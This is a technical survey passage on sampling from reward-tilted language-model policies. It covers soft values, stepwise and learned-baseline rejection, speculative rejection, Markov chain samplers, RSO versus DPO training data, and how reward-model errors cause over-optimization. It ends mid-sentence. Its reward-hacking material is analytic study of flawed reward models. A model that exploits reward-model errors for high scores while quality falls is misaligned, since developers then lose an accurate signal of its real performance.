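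Best-of-n ignores the size of reward differences. If those differences are the log-odds of human preferences, it discards useful information about how much a choice matters. But Gui and colleagues point out that preference judgments alone determine only the order of the responses, so any transformation of the rewards that preserves that order fits the judgments equally well. If only the order is meaningful, best-of-n loses no information by ignoring the size of the differences.

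## Rejecting partial responses and improving the proposal

An exact sampler needs at least M draws on average if it draws complete responses from the reference model. It can use much less computation if it rejects responses partway through or draws from a better model. Rejecting a response partway through requires a score for unfinished text that accounts for everything the model might write next.

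### The soft value of a partial response

That score is the soft value, the logarithm of the average V(prefix) that appears in the tilted policy's next-token probabilities:

```
v(prefix) = log E[ exp(r(x, y)/β) | prefix ]
```

The average is over the reference model's completions of the prefix. A finished response has soft value r(x, y)/β, and the empty prefix has soft value log Z(x).

The tilted policy therefore multiplies the reference model's probability of each next token by exp( v(prefix + token) − v(prefix) ). When we multiply these probabilities over all the tokens of a response y, every intermediate soft value cancels. With the prompt omitted from the notation, the product is π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so tilting every step by the soft value reproduces π* exactly. *PITA* (2025) proves the same result by induction backwards from the last token. A step can also be a sentence, or one of the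 many passes in which a diffusion model refines its output.

The soft value can rank openings differently from their average reward. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 1, while another leads to a reward of 4 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. The second has a lower average reward, 0.4, but at β = 1 its soft value is 1.85, while the first's is 1. If the reference model uses both openings equally often, the tilted policy picks the second 70% of the time.

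With soft values, a sampler can run the acceptance test at every step. It proposes a next step from the reference model and accepts it with probability exp(v(new prefix) − b), where b is an upper bound on the soft value of every possible next prefix.

Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, the reference model gets each one right half the time, and a response earns a reward of 1 only if all 20 are right. If the temperature is low enough that the tilted policy nearly always returns a correct response, the compute required is roughly as follows.

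| Method | Steps generated on average |
|---|---|
| Reject whole responses | 21 million |
| Reject steps, with the same b everywhere | 2.1 million |
| Reject steps, with the lowest valid b for each prefix | 40 |

A whole response passes about once in a million attempts, because the 20 chances of one half multiply. With the lowest valid b for each prefix, the sampler makes about two proposals per step, and the total is the sum over steps. Using the same b = B/β at every prefix loses most of this advantage. The expected number of proposals at a prefix is exp(b − v(prefix)), which equals M at the empty prefix, so the first step alone takes about a million proposals.

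*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* shows that, given true soft values, the computation required grows with the number of steps times the largest density ratio at any single step. That ratio never exceeds M, and for a response of H steps it can be as low as 2 even when M is 2^H or more.

### When the soft value is only an estimate

Soft values are as hard to compute as Z, so developers usually train a network to predict them from sampled completions. True soft values satisfy a recursion in which exp(v) at a prefix is the average of exp(v) over the possible next steps. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) points out that estimates may not satisfy this recursion.

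Small errors of this kind can build up over a long response. In an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, the reference model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and the target is a random string with no *c*. The estimates are correct except for prefixes ending in *a*, where they are too high by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.1, the sampler writes *a* with probability 52.4% instead of 50%. The total variation distance from the target is about 0.02 for one letter, 0.19 for 100 letters and 0.66 for 1,600.

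In another example, the estimate for each prefix is the true value from one step earlier. This estimate of exp(v) is always correct to within a factor of two, but it is the same for every possible next step, so the sampler's output has the same distribution as the reference model's.

Errors do not build up in this way if the estimates satisfy the recursion, because the estimates are then the exact soft values for some other reward. In that case, the sampler draws exactly from that reward's tilted policy.

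### Learned bounds for each step

Even with good soft values, the sampler needs a suitable b for each prefix. The method of Madhow and colleagues, Learnable Chernoff Baselines, trains a model to predict one, which they call a baseline. The sampler accepts a proposed step with probability

```
min( 1, exp( v̂(new prefix) − b(old prefix) ) )
```

where v̂ is the estimated soft value. A baseline that is too low clips the acceptance probability, as with a reward bound that is too low, and one that is too high wastes proposals. The training objective penalizes both errors. The user chooses a tolerance δ, the largest share of proposals allowed to exceed the baseline. A Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for the probability of large values, gives the margin to add to the learned prediction. Lowering δ brings the output closer to its target but takes more proposals.

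The main guarantee, leaving out a term for the finite amount of training data, is

```
TV(output, estimated target) ≤ 2δ/(1 − c)² · Σ_t exp(J_t)
```

J_t is the lowest achievable value of the training objective at step t, and c limits the share of proposals that may exceed the baseline at any single prefix. The "estimated target" is the distribution obtained by tilting each step by v̂. Its distance from π* depends on the accuracy of v̂, which a separate theorem covers. For rewards between −B and B, that distance is at most

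```
½ · exp(2B/β) · √( sum over steps of the mean squared error of v̂ )
```

With B = 1, β = 0.5 and 100 steps, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 requires estimates with a typical error below 0.0004 at every step.

Madhow and colleagues tested the method in three settings. They measured compute by "effective N", the number of model calls divided by the number needed for an ordinary sample.

The first was a diffusion model that generates points in two dimensions, with a reward of 1 for points in a region that the model reaches about once in 1,000 samples. Learned baselines had an effective N of 5.5, compared with 69 for stepwise rejection with a fixed bound, a 12.5-fold reduction. Best-of-n needed n = 40 to produce similar-looking results, about seven times as many calls as the learned baselines.

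Neither rejection method reached the true tilted policy, because the value estimates were inaccurate. With learned baselines, about 5% of samples fell in the rewarded region, the same as with best-of-45. The tilted policy would put about 14% there at the temperature used, 0.2. Taking the best of three guided samples closed most of the gap, at an effective N of 10.

The second test used LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter language model that starts from a fully masked text and fills in the words over many passes. Its task was to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and each correct letter earned a third of a point.

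| Method | Average reward | All three letters correct | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.766 | 52% | 32 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 75% | 64 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 74% | 39 |
| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 82% | 51 |
| Stepwise rejection with a fixed bound, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 83% | 403 |

Learned baselines matched or beat best-of-2 with 20–40% fewer calls. The reward distribution was also close to that of fixed-bound rejection, although total variation distance between texts is too hard to measure directly. But the task is easy, since the unguided model gets it right half the time, and the method was trained on the one prompt used in the test. Training used 7,500 sampled responses, and the savings over best-of-2 make up for these only after roughly 9,500 to 18,500 outputs. The test also used δ = 0.5, where the guarantee's upper limit is at least 1 for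 a single step and so does not constrain the output's accuracy.

The third test used 102 prompts held out from training, from a set of 512 that all asked LLaDA to complete a polite refusal. A reward model scored the completions. With β set to 0.45 standard deviations of reward, learned baselines raised the average reward by 0.50 standard deviations at an effective N of 1.75, while best-of-2 raised it by 0.55 at an effective N of 2. Using best-of-2 on three quarters of the requests and a single draw on the rest would also average 1.75 calls per request, but would raise the reward by only about 0.41 standard deviations.

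That is a useful saving, but the prompts all followed one template. Also, the value model in this test predicted the average reward of completions instead of the soft value, so even perfect predictions would not have produced the tilted policy. It remains open whether soft values can be estimated well enough for long and varied chatbot answers.

### Scoring unfinished text with an ordinary reward model

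An earlier method avoids training a value model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, build a response in segments and use the reward model's score for the unfinished text in place of the soft value. A segment ends when the model becomes unsure of the next token, as measured by the entropy of its next-token probabilities, or after a limit such as 32 tokens. The sampler accepts a segment with probability

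```
min( 1, exp( (r(prefix + segment) − τ)/β ) )
```

The threshold τ is near the average reward and rises as the response gets longer.

Li and colleagues report that their method takes about 70% less decoding time than existing methods of steering a model during generation. GPT-4 and Claude 3, as judges, rated its output at least as good as the alternatives in over 90% of comparisons. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, scores for text cut at points of uncertainty correlated strongly with scores for the full responses.

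That correlation supports using partial scores to filter out bad openings, but the method is exact only if a prefix's score equals β times its soft value, or differs from it by an amount that is the same for every possible next segment. Li and colleagues instead link the scores to the average reward of completions, and in the example of the two openings, that average is higher for the wrong one. The low threshold causes further error. Any segment that scores above it passes, so the sampler removes poor segments but does not favor excellent ones over good ones.

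*Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) describes a similar approach that needs no threshold. It draws several candidates for the next reasoning step and selects one with soft best-of-n, so it samples only approximately from the tilted distribution for that step.

### Stopping weak candidates early

Scoring partial responses can also speed up best-of-n. Sun, Haider and colleagues introduced speculative rejection in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024). The algorithm starts thousands of responses at once, more than the processor's memory could hold if they were all completed. Each time memory runs low, a reward model scores the unfinished responses and the algorithm drops a fixed share of them, starting with the lowest-scoring. It returns the highest-scoring response among those that finish.

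In one example, the scores of 1,000 Llama 3 responses after 256 tokens roughly predicted their final scores. Dropping every response that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved 85.5% of the tokens. The algorithm cannot use this cutoff in practice, because the winner is only known once all the responses are finished. In the full experiments, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to match the rewards that speculative rejection obtained on one, with similar waiting times.

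Later work applies the idea to mathematical reasoning, where some reward models are trained to score individual steps. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) finds that scores on the first third of a step rank candidates fairly reliably. Early rejection improved accuracy by up to 3.5% for a Qwen model with four candidates, but by at most 0.3% for a Llama model.

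*Cut Your Losses!* (2026) adds a small trained module called STOP to the language model itself. The module predicts how promising a partial solution is, using labels estimated from sampled completions. If its score were an accurate probability p of reaching a correct answer, it would also give the soft value for a pass/fail reward at any temperature:

```
v(prefix) = log( 1 + p·(exp(1/β) − 1) )
```

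A pruning module of this kind could therefore guide a stepwise sampler, though STOP only uses it to decide which attempts to abandon.

Speculative rejection may discard a response that scores poorly when partial but would have had the highest final score. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) uses a safer rule for searches that keep the k best candidates at each step. It drops a candidate once k finished candidates have higher scores, which does not affect the result because that candidate can no longer be selected.

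Exact rejection sampling allows similar lossless pruning. The acceptance test compares the reward with a random threshold, B + β·log u, which the sampler can draw before generating the response. It can then stop as soon as the highest reward that any completion could earn falls below the threshold, because every completion would be rejected. In the 20-step problem, the sampler could nearly always stop at the first wrong step, reducing the number of generated steps from 21 million to about 2.1 million. This requires a guaranteed upper limit on the final reward, which a checking program might provide but a reward model's partial score does not.

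### Intermediate temperatures

Approaching the target in stages can also raise a low acceptance rate. Xiong and colleagues give an example with β = 0.1 where the sampler accepts only about 0.00004 of its draws. They propose a sequence of tilted policies with falling temperatures, each used as the proposal for the next. With 11 stages, each stage accepts about 40% of its draws, which they describe as an exponential improvement.

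However, the sampler has to obtain the draws for each stage from somewhere. If it gets them by rejection from the stage before, the acceptance rates multiply:

```
stage i:    aᵢ = (Zᵢ/Zᵢ₋₁) · exp( −B·(1/βᵢ − 1/βᵢ₋₁) )

a₁ · a₂ · … · a_N = Z · exp(−B/β)
```

Here Zᵢ is the normalizer at temperature βᵢ, and stage 0 is the reference model, where 1/β₀ = 0 and Z₀ = 1. The intermediate terms cancel, leaving the single-stage acceptance rate for whole responses. In Xiong and colleagues' example, staging splits one test into 11, and a response passes all of them with probability 0.40¹¹, which is again about 0.00004.

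The same holds for the earlier task with a 5% pass rate. The acceptance rate is 0.399 from the reference model to β = 1 and 0.447 from there to β = 0.5. Their product is 0.179, which is the acceptance rate for going directly from the reference model to β = 0.5.

Staging helps if developers train a model to imitate an intermediate policy. Each draw for the next stage then takes one generation instead of many, and the model can be reused across prompts. Xiong and colleagues trained a new model at each stage, and their final model scored 2.59 on a held-out reward model, compared with 2.25 for a model trained on rejection samples from a single stage. This compares the quality of the trained models, so it doesn't show that staging by itself saves draws.

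A trained model q will not match the intermediate policy perfectly. To sample exactly from the final target, the acceptance probability must be proportional to π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/q(y). The sampler then needs the probability of each response under both models and an upper bound on this ratio. If it uses only the rewards, as in the simple test, the trained model's errors carry over into the output.

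### Markov chain samplers

A Markov chain sampler needs neither a reward bound nor a soft value. It repeatedly revises a single response, in such a way that the response's distribution approaches π*. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) presents one such method, QAlign, which uses a way of proposing revisions called QUEST that Faria and colleagues introduced in 2024:

```
draw a response y from π0
repeat T times
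    pick a random position in y
    keep the text before it, and let π0 rewrite the rest to give y′
    replace y with y′ with probability
        min( 1, exp( (r(y′) − r(y))/β ) · length(y)/length(y′) )
return y
```

This is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method. The length ratio corrects for longer responses having more positions to choose from. Z, B and the reference model's probabilities all cancel, so the sampler only needs the difference between two rewards. The distribution converges to the tilted policy from any starting response, but is generally only approximate after a finite number of revisions.

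To compare the chain with rejection sampling, suppose it rewrites the entire response at every revision and ignores length. Each revision moves to each response y′ with probability at least π*(y′)/M, so after T revisions the chain's total variation distance from the target is at most (1 − 1/M)^T. With pass/fail rewards, its error after n total draws equals that of truncated rejection sampling with the last draw as fallback. The chain does not need to know B, but the truncated sampler can stop as soon as it accepts a draw.

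Rewriting only part of a response takes less computation and can preserve a good opening while improving the rest. But successive responses then share their opening, which *Sample, Don't Search* identifies as a limit on how fast the chain can explore. In a 200-token response, a revision has a 1 in 200 chance of starting at the first token, so a bad first token may last for hundreds of revisions. Raising T reduces the error, but it is impossible to be certain from the chain's output that T is large enough.

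*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* combines a Markov chain with estimated soft values in a method called VGB, which moves randomly among partial responses by adding or deleting one token at a time. If the sampler can evaluate the reward of finished responses, those responses follow π* exactly in the long run, even when the estimates for partial responses are wrong. Deleting tokens lets the sampler undo choices that looked good only because of such an error. In tests on generating balanced brackets and Python test cases, VGB came closer to the intended distribution than simpler sampling methods.

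## Rejection sampling for preference training data

Developers can also use rejection sampling to produce training data. They then make the extra draws only once, before release, and the trained model answers each prompt with a single draw. In 2023, Liu and colleagues at Google built a training method on this idea, statistical rejection sampling optimization (RSO). RSO selects responses with the acceptance test, pairs them, uses a ranking model to label the better response in each pair, and trains a language model on the labels.

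### Learning a policy from preferences

RSO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. DPO trains a language model directly on pairs of responses that people have compared, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. The derivation starts by solving the formula for the tilted policy for the reward:

```
r(x, y) = β·log( π*(y|x)/π0(y|x) ) + β·log Z(x)
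```

The log-odds that people prefer y₁ to y₂ are the difference d between their rewards, in which Z(x) cancels:

```
d = β·log( π*(y₁|x)/π0(y₁|x) ) − β·log( π*(y₂|x)/π0(y₂|x) )

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1/(1 + exp(−d))
```

DPO replaces π* with a trainable network and adjusts its weights to make the observed choices as likely as possible. This is logistic regression, with d computed from the network's probabilities for the two responses.

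The DPO experiments used comparisons between responses that other models had written. Liu and colleagues object that a true maximum-likelihood estimate of π* requires both responses in each pair to come from π*.

That claim is too strong, because the formula holds for any two responses, as they acknowledge, and logistic regression doesn't need examples from a particular distribution. Any source of pairs would lead to the same π*, given unlimited pairs covering every possible response and a network flexible enough to fit them.

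The better argument for drawing pairs from π* is that data are limited. A network learns most about the kinds of responses it sees, and if a weak model wrote the pairs, many labels only show which of two poor responses is less bad. Xiong and colleagues similarly argue that offline methods such as DPO converge to the optimal policy only if the data cover the whole space of prompts and responses, which is hardly possible in practice. Pairs from π* at least concentrate the labels on the kinds of responses the trained policy is meant to produce. But they contain few bad responses, so the loss does little to keep the probability of bad responses low.

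People can't label pairs from π* until those pairs can be sampled, so RSO trains a ranking model on the existing human comparisons and uses it both to approximate π* and to label the new pairs.

### From a ranker to a reward

The ranker is T5-XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters. It takes a prompt and two responses marked A and B, and outputs one of the letters. Liu and colleagues use the probability it gives to "A" as an estimate of the probability that people would prefer response A. They randomly swap the two responses so that the ranker does not learn to favor a position. On held-out human comparisons, it picks the preferred response 73% of the time for summaries and 70% for an AI assistant's answers.

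The ranker supplies the probability p in the reward log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance that a candidate beats the baseline response. Under the preference model this equals the candidate's reward minus the baseline's, so the baseline has no effect on the acceptance test. At the usual setting of β = 0.5, the weight of a candidate in the tilted policy has a simple form:

```
exp(r/β) = ( p/(1 − p) )²
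```

A candidate that beats the baseline 90% of the time has odds of 9 to 1, so its weight is 81 times that of a candidate that wins half the time.

The scores are less reliable if the ranker is inconsistent, for example if it ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. The order of the candidates can then depend on which baseline happened to be used. Liu and colleagues mention that one could fit the scores to comparisons between all pairs of candidates, but leave this for future work.

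### From 64 candidates to four pairs

For each prompt, RSO draws 64 candidates from the reference model, scores them and selects eight:

```
merge identical candidates
repeat until 8 responses are selected
    set b to the highest reward left in the pool
    for each response y left in the pool
        draw u uniformly from [0, 1]
        select y if u < exp( (r(y) − b)/β )
        stop if this makes 8
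    remove the selected responses from the pool
```

The response with the highest remaining reward is always accepted, so each complete pass through the pool selects at least one response, and selecting eight takes at most eight passes. As β approaches zero, the procedure selects the eight highest-scoring candidates. When β is very large, it selects the first eight in the pool, which amounts to a random choice.

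The eight responses form four pairs. The ranker labels the winner in each pair, and the policy then trains on the labeled pairs. Liu and colleagues tried DPO's logistic loss and two versions of a hinge loss, one of them from an earlier method called SLiC. A hinge loss is zero once the winner leads by a set margin.

Each prompt requires 64 generated responses and 67 ranker comparisons, 63 for scoring and four for labelling. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking together take less than 10% of total training time. Both steps run once per prompt and can be parallelized over the whole dataset, while training passes over the data several times. Training also needs only one network, the policy, whereas PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, needs four.

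### Is the sampling exact?

Liu and colleagues prove that the algorithm can generate distinct samples from π* as the number of candidates goes to infinity. The proof is the usual one for rejection sampling, with B replaced by the largest reward among responses not yet selected. With 64 candidates, the algorithm is only approximate.

Take a pool of four candidates with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, in random order, at β = 0.5. The candidate with reward 1 always passes the test, and each of the others passes with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%. The top candidate is the first one selected if every candidate ahead of it fails, and there are equally likely to be none, one, two or three ahead of it:

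```
RSO:            ( 1 + 0.865 + 0.865² + 0.865³ ) / 4 = 0.81
exact tilting:  e² / (e² + 3)                       = 0.71
```

Soft best-of-n tilts the pool exactly. RSO favors the top candidate more because it tests each candidate only once per pass, so a rejected candidate is not tested again before the top one comes up.

Removing selected responses has the opposite effect on the full set of eight. Suppose one candidate out of 64 scores 5β above the rest, which all have the same reward. Exact tilting of the pool gives it a probability of 70%, so eight independent draws would include it between five and six times on average. RSO can include it only once, along with seven ordinary responses. Excluding repeats is sensible for training, because a pair of identical responses provides no training signal, but it leaves the eight responses far from a sample of the tilted policy.

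Choosing from a fixed pool limits how overrepresented a response can be here too, and keeping eight of the 64 lowers that limit to a factor of eight, however high the response's reward. For the earlier bell curve with σ = 2β, the tilted policy's average reward is 2σ, but even the eight best of 64 draws average only about 1.6σ.

Merging duplicates makes the theorem false for the published code, though it matters little for long responses, which rarely repeat within a pool of 64. How often a response appears in the pool reflects how likely it is under the reference model, and merging discards this information. In the example with responses A, B and C at β = 1, an unlimited pool would shrink to one copy of each. If the responses were tested in order of first appearance, C would be the first selected 64% of the time, compared with 34% under the tilted policy.

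Two further departures would remain even with a perfect sampler, because the candidates come from a modified reference model. Sampling uses a temperature of 0.7 (the next-token setting, not β) and allows only the 40 most likely tokens at each step. The algorithm therefore tilts this sharper distribution, which never produces a response containing a token outside the top 40, while the loss as written compares the policy with π0 itself.

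The loss also has its own temperature, γ, which replaces β in the formula for d. DPO uses one value for both, but Liu and colleagues sample with β = 0.5 and train with γ = 0.05. If training fitted the preference probabilities perfectly, it would produce the tilted policy at temperature 0.05. Under that policy, a response that beats the baseline 90% of the time has about 10¹⁹ times the weight of one that wins half the time, compared with 81 times under the policy that RSO samples from. Real training is far from a perfect fit, but the pairs still do not come from the policy that the loss is estimating. Drawing them from that policy was the original reason for using rejection sampling.

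### Results on summaries and dialogue

Liu and colleagues used two datasets in their main experiments. Reddit TL;DR contains forum posts with short summaries and 93,000 human comparisons. AnthropicHH contains conversations with an AI assistant, and they used only the part about helpfulness. They trained a policy with 770 million parameters and, in a second experiment, one with 11 billion.

The table shows how often a larger language model, PaLM 2-L, preferred the trained policy's output to the dataset's reference text. All rows use the logistic loss, so the first row is ordinary DPO.

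| Training pairs | Reddit, 770M | AnthropicHH, 770M | Reddit, 11B | AnthropicHH, 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing pairs, labelled by people | 67.7% | 24.0% | 85.0% | 52.8% |
| Plain draws, labelled by the ranker | 69.0% | 39.6% | 85.7% | 66.8% |
| Rejection-sampled, labelled by the ranker | 71.9% | 41.0% | 86.0% | 70.3% |

RSO does best in every column, but most of its advantage over DPO on AnthropicHH comes from drawing responses from the reference model and labeling them with the ranker. With the smaller policy, this provides 15.5 of the 17 points gained, without any rejection sampling. Rejection sampling adds 1.4 points there and 2.8 on Reddit. With the other two losses, it adds between 1.9 and 2.6 points.

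Liu and colleagues suggest that the ranker's labels help so much, even though the ranker learned from the same human comparisons, because judging two responses is easier to learn than writing a good one. Xiong and colleagues offer a similar explanation and compare the method to semi-supervised learning, where a model trained on a small labelled dataset labels a larger one.

Liu and colleagues also scored the policies with a second reward model, which they call the gold reward model. Rejection sampling raised the win rate under this model from 78.1% to 82.2% on Reddit, but only from 58.7% to 59.2% on AnthropicHH. The gold model was trained on the same data as the ranker and may make the same mistakes, so this isn't an independent check.

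The human ratings are more persuasive. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three responses to the same prompt, one from each training method, and chose the best. Three raters judged each task, and the majority chose RSO's summary 48% of the time on Reddit, DPO's 21% and the summary from the policy trained on plain draws 10%. On AnthropicHH the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%, in the same order. The remaining cases had no clear winner. The average quality scores on Reddit were closer together, at 4.02, 3.84 and 3.74 out of 5.

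The human ratings support RSO as a whole but cast doubt on the automatic scores. On Reddit, plain draws with the ranker's labels scored higher than DPO with the language-model judge and both reward models, but the human raters preferred DPO by two to one.

### More candidates, or better selection?

The comparison between plain draws and RSO is uneven because the plain method generates only eight responses per prompt, while RSO generates 64 and keeps eight. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained on all 64 plain draws. They tried putting each response in one pair and, separately, running a knockout tournament, in which winners are paired again, so high-scoring responses appear in more pairs. The win rates are for the 770-million-parameter policy on Reddit, with PaLM 2-L as the judge.

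| Responses | Pairing | Pairs per prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 plain draws | Matched once | 4 | 68.5% |
| 8 plain draws | Tournament | 7 | 68.6% |
| 64 plain draws | Matched once | 32 | 68.8% |
| 64 plain draws | Tournament | 63 | 71.1% |
| 8 selected by RSO from 64 | Matched once | 4 | 71.9% |
| 8 selected by RSO from 64 | Tournament | 7 | 71.7% |

Having more responses makes almost no difference if the pairing is random, so RSO's gain doesn't come simply from its larger pool. But the tournament over 64 responses comes within 0.8 points of RSO without any acceptance test. Part of that gap could be noise, since the policy in the first row scored 69.0% in the main results and 68.5% here, with the same ranker score both times. The gain seems to come from giving high-scoring responses a larger role in training, which a tournament also does. However, RSO needs only four pairs instead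 of the tournament's 63.

Liu and colleagues' test of β comes closest to comparing rejection sampling with best-of-n. They tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on the Reddit dataset, and the policy trained with 0.5 had the highest win rate. Since β = 0 selects the eight highest-scoring candidates, rejection sampling with a moderate β produced better training data than simply keeping the highest-scoring candidates.

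"Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization" argues that taking the top candidates leads to reward hacking because it trusts the reward model too much. The β test can't show this, because it measured success with the ranker itself, so a policy that had learned to exploit the ranker's errors would have scored well. A more likely explanation is that the top eight candidates are too similar in quality, so the labels within each pair carry little information. The test also varies the strength of selection, not its accuracy. None of the experiments compares RSO with a more exact sampler at the same β, so they can't show whether exactness helps.

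Liu and colleagues also compared RSO with RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-of-n responses. RAFT's win rates were much lower, at 53.8% on Reddit and 25.0% on AnthropicHH. But RAFT trains the model to imitate the winning responses and doesn't use the losing ones, so the gap reflects the difference in loss function as well as the choice of responses.

### Later comparisons

Xiong and colleagues repeated the comparison a few months later with a 3-billion-parameter model and β = 0.1. The RSO model, which was also the single-stage model in their staging experiment, scored 2.25 on a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment, compared with 2.15 for DPO and 0.27 for the starting model. When GPT-4 compared RSO with DPO on 100 prompts, RSO won 36, lost 30 and tied 34, a difference too small to settle much. They used the larger reward model to pick the best version of DPO, which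 gave DPO an advantage, but RSO's responses were longer (275 on average, compared with 241), which may have helped RSO because many reward models favor length.

They also warn that at low acceptance rates, a fixed pool may contain too few good candidates to approximate the target, and that training on the selected responses can then work worse than ordinary DPO. When they moved to a 7-billion-parameter model, they used best-of-8 to find high-scoring responses for training.

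The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes RSO as a distribution correction for DPO. By then many developers were already training with DPO on their own model's responses, which reduces the need for such a correction. In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024) tested what rejection sampling adds in that situation. For their baseline, they drew five responses per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, scored them with a reward model, and trained with DPO on the best and worst.

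Their version of RSO replaces each reward with its percentile P among the candidates for that prompt, and accepts a response with probability

```
exp( (P − 1)/τ )
```

where τ plays the role of β. Percentiles put all prompts on the same scale, so the acceptance rate hardly varies between them. The target is then a policy tilted by rank, which generally differs from π*. The best and worst of the accepted responses form the training pair.

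After tuning τ, Zhao and colleagues found an average gain of 0.09 percentage points over DPO across four win rates, two judged by GPT-4 and two by Llama 3 70B. The individual changes ranged from −1.9 to +1.1 points. When they added rejection sampling to a version of DPO that corrects for response length, the average fell by 0.93 points, and they left rejection sampling out of their final method.

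This test comes closer to isolating the acceptance step than the original experiments, because the baseline also uses fresh responses labeled by a reward model. But changing the sampler also shrinks the contrast within each pair, because the worst of several accepted responses is usually better than the worst of five plain draws. The result covers only one model and a rank-based variant, so it doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere.

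*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists the quality and coverage of the preference data as a limitation of DPO, and cites studies in which PPO, with careful tuning and fresh samples from the current policy, matches or beats DPO on difficult tasks. Fresh samples do not require an acceptance test, however, and the baseline of Zhao and colleagues gets them from five ordinary draws per prompt.

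## Which sampler does better when the reward model is wrong

The reward model's score r(x, y) only estimates a response's true quality q(x, y), which the sampler cannot access. Exact sampling and best-of-n both select responses using r, so both can over-optimize it, raising the average score while the average quality falls.

Whether this happens depends on where the errors are. Suppose the quality of the reference model's responses follows a bell curve, and the reward model adds independent bell-curve noise with the same spread. A response that scores two units above average is then expected to be one unit better than average. For every method, the gain in average quality is half the gain in average reward, so best-of-n's advantage in reward carries over to quality, and stronger selection never lowers average quality.

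The comparison changes if the errors are among the top scores. Suppose 90% of the reference model's responses are ordinary, with quality 0, and just under 10% are good, with quality 0.2. One in 10,000 is flawed, with quality 0 but a reward model score of 1. All the other scores are correct. The table shows what each method returns; "χ² penalty" is an alternative target explained below.

| Method | Good | Flawed | Average quality | Average draws |
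|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 0.01% | 0.020 | 1 |
| Best-of-64 | 99% | 0.6% | 0.198 | 64 |
| Best-of-8,192 | 44% | 56% | 0.088 | 8,192 |
| Tilted policy, β = 0.2 | 23% | 1.3% | 0.046 | 125 |
| Tilted policy, β = 0.13 | 29% | 14% | 0.059 | 1,383 |
| Tilted policy, β = 0.1 | 19% | 57% | 0.038 | 5,735 |
| χ² penalty | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0.199 | 50 |

Best-of-n does well with 64 draws and badly with 8,192. The tilted policy does badly at every temperature β, even at its best setting of about 0.13. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of a good response against an ordinary one by 7.4, but the odds of a flawed response against an ordinary one by 22,026. Raising β makes flawed responses less likely, but then the policy hardly favors good responses over ordinary ones.

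For the exact samplers, the share of flawed responses is the average number of draws divided by 10,000, because a response with the top score always passes the acceptance test. Best-of-n follows nearly the same rule when n is small, so all the methods return about the same share of flawed responses for the same number of draws. They differ in how many good responses they return.

### Regret and coverage

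*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* turns this kind of example into a general theory. It compares the sampler's output with some better policy π_c, which could be any policy the developer would like to match. The quantities it uses, with the prompt left out, are

```
regret = E_{y∼π_c}[ q(y) ] − E_{y∼output}[ q(y) ]

ε²     = E_{y∼π0}[ (r(y) − q(y))² ]

C      = E_{y∼π_c}[ π_c(y)/π0(y) ]       average coverage
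C∞     = max_y π_c(y)/π0(y)              uniform coverage
```

Regret is the quality lost by using the sampler instead of π_c, and ε is the typical error of the reward model on the reference model's responses. Both coverage numbers measure how rare π_c's responses are under the reference model, so lower is better. (Sriraman and Block's "coverage", mentioned earlier, is a different quantity.) C is never larger than C∞ and can be much smaller. If π_c is the tilted policy for the earlier bell curve with σ = 2β, cut off at 5σ, then C is about 46 and C∞ is about 3,000.

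Coverage matters because developers can check a reward model only on responses they can sample. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any other policy π satisfies

```
E_{y∼π}[ |r(y) − q(y)| ] ≤ ε · √( E_{y∼π}[ π(y)/π0(y) ] )
```

A policy with an average coverage of 100 can therefore have an average error ten times ε. For example, if ε is 0.05, the reward model could be wrong by 0.5 on 1% of the reference model's responses and right on the rest. A policy that returns only responses from that 1% has an average error of 0.5.

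No amount of computation fixes this, because the scores do not show whether the affected responses are excellent or ordinary. The paper proves that for any selection method and any coverage C from 16 up to the largest possible value, there are problems on which regret is at least ¼·ε·√C.

### Why best-of-n has a best n

For best-of-n, with scores and qualities between 0 and B, the paper proves that

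```
regret ≲ B·C·log(B/ε)/n + ε·√n
```

where ≲ leaves out a constant factor and n must be at least a constant times C·log(B/ε). The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a response as good as those of π_c. The second term grows. Best-of-n returns no response more than n times as often as the reference model does, so its own average coverage is at most n, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound becomes ε·√n.

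With B = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, both terms of the best-of-n bound equal 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 the first term is negligible, but the second is 1, the full range of quality. The best n gives a regret of about (B·C·ε²)^(1/3), or 0.1 here, while ε·√C is 0.03. The ratio between the two grows as reward models improve. Reducing ε by a factor of eight lowers ε·√C by the same factor but lowers the best-of-n bound by a factor of four.

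For any n, the paper constructs a problem with low C on which the regret of best-of-n is of order ε^(2/3), up to logarithms, so a tighter proof would not improve this rate. The problem may differ for each n. The result shows that knowing C and ε is not enough to choose a good n, but it does not rule out finding one by measuring quality on the actual task.

Best-of-n has a much better guarantee when uniform coverage is low. With n close to C∞·log(B/ε), its regret is at most of order

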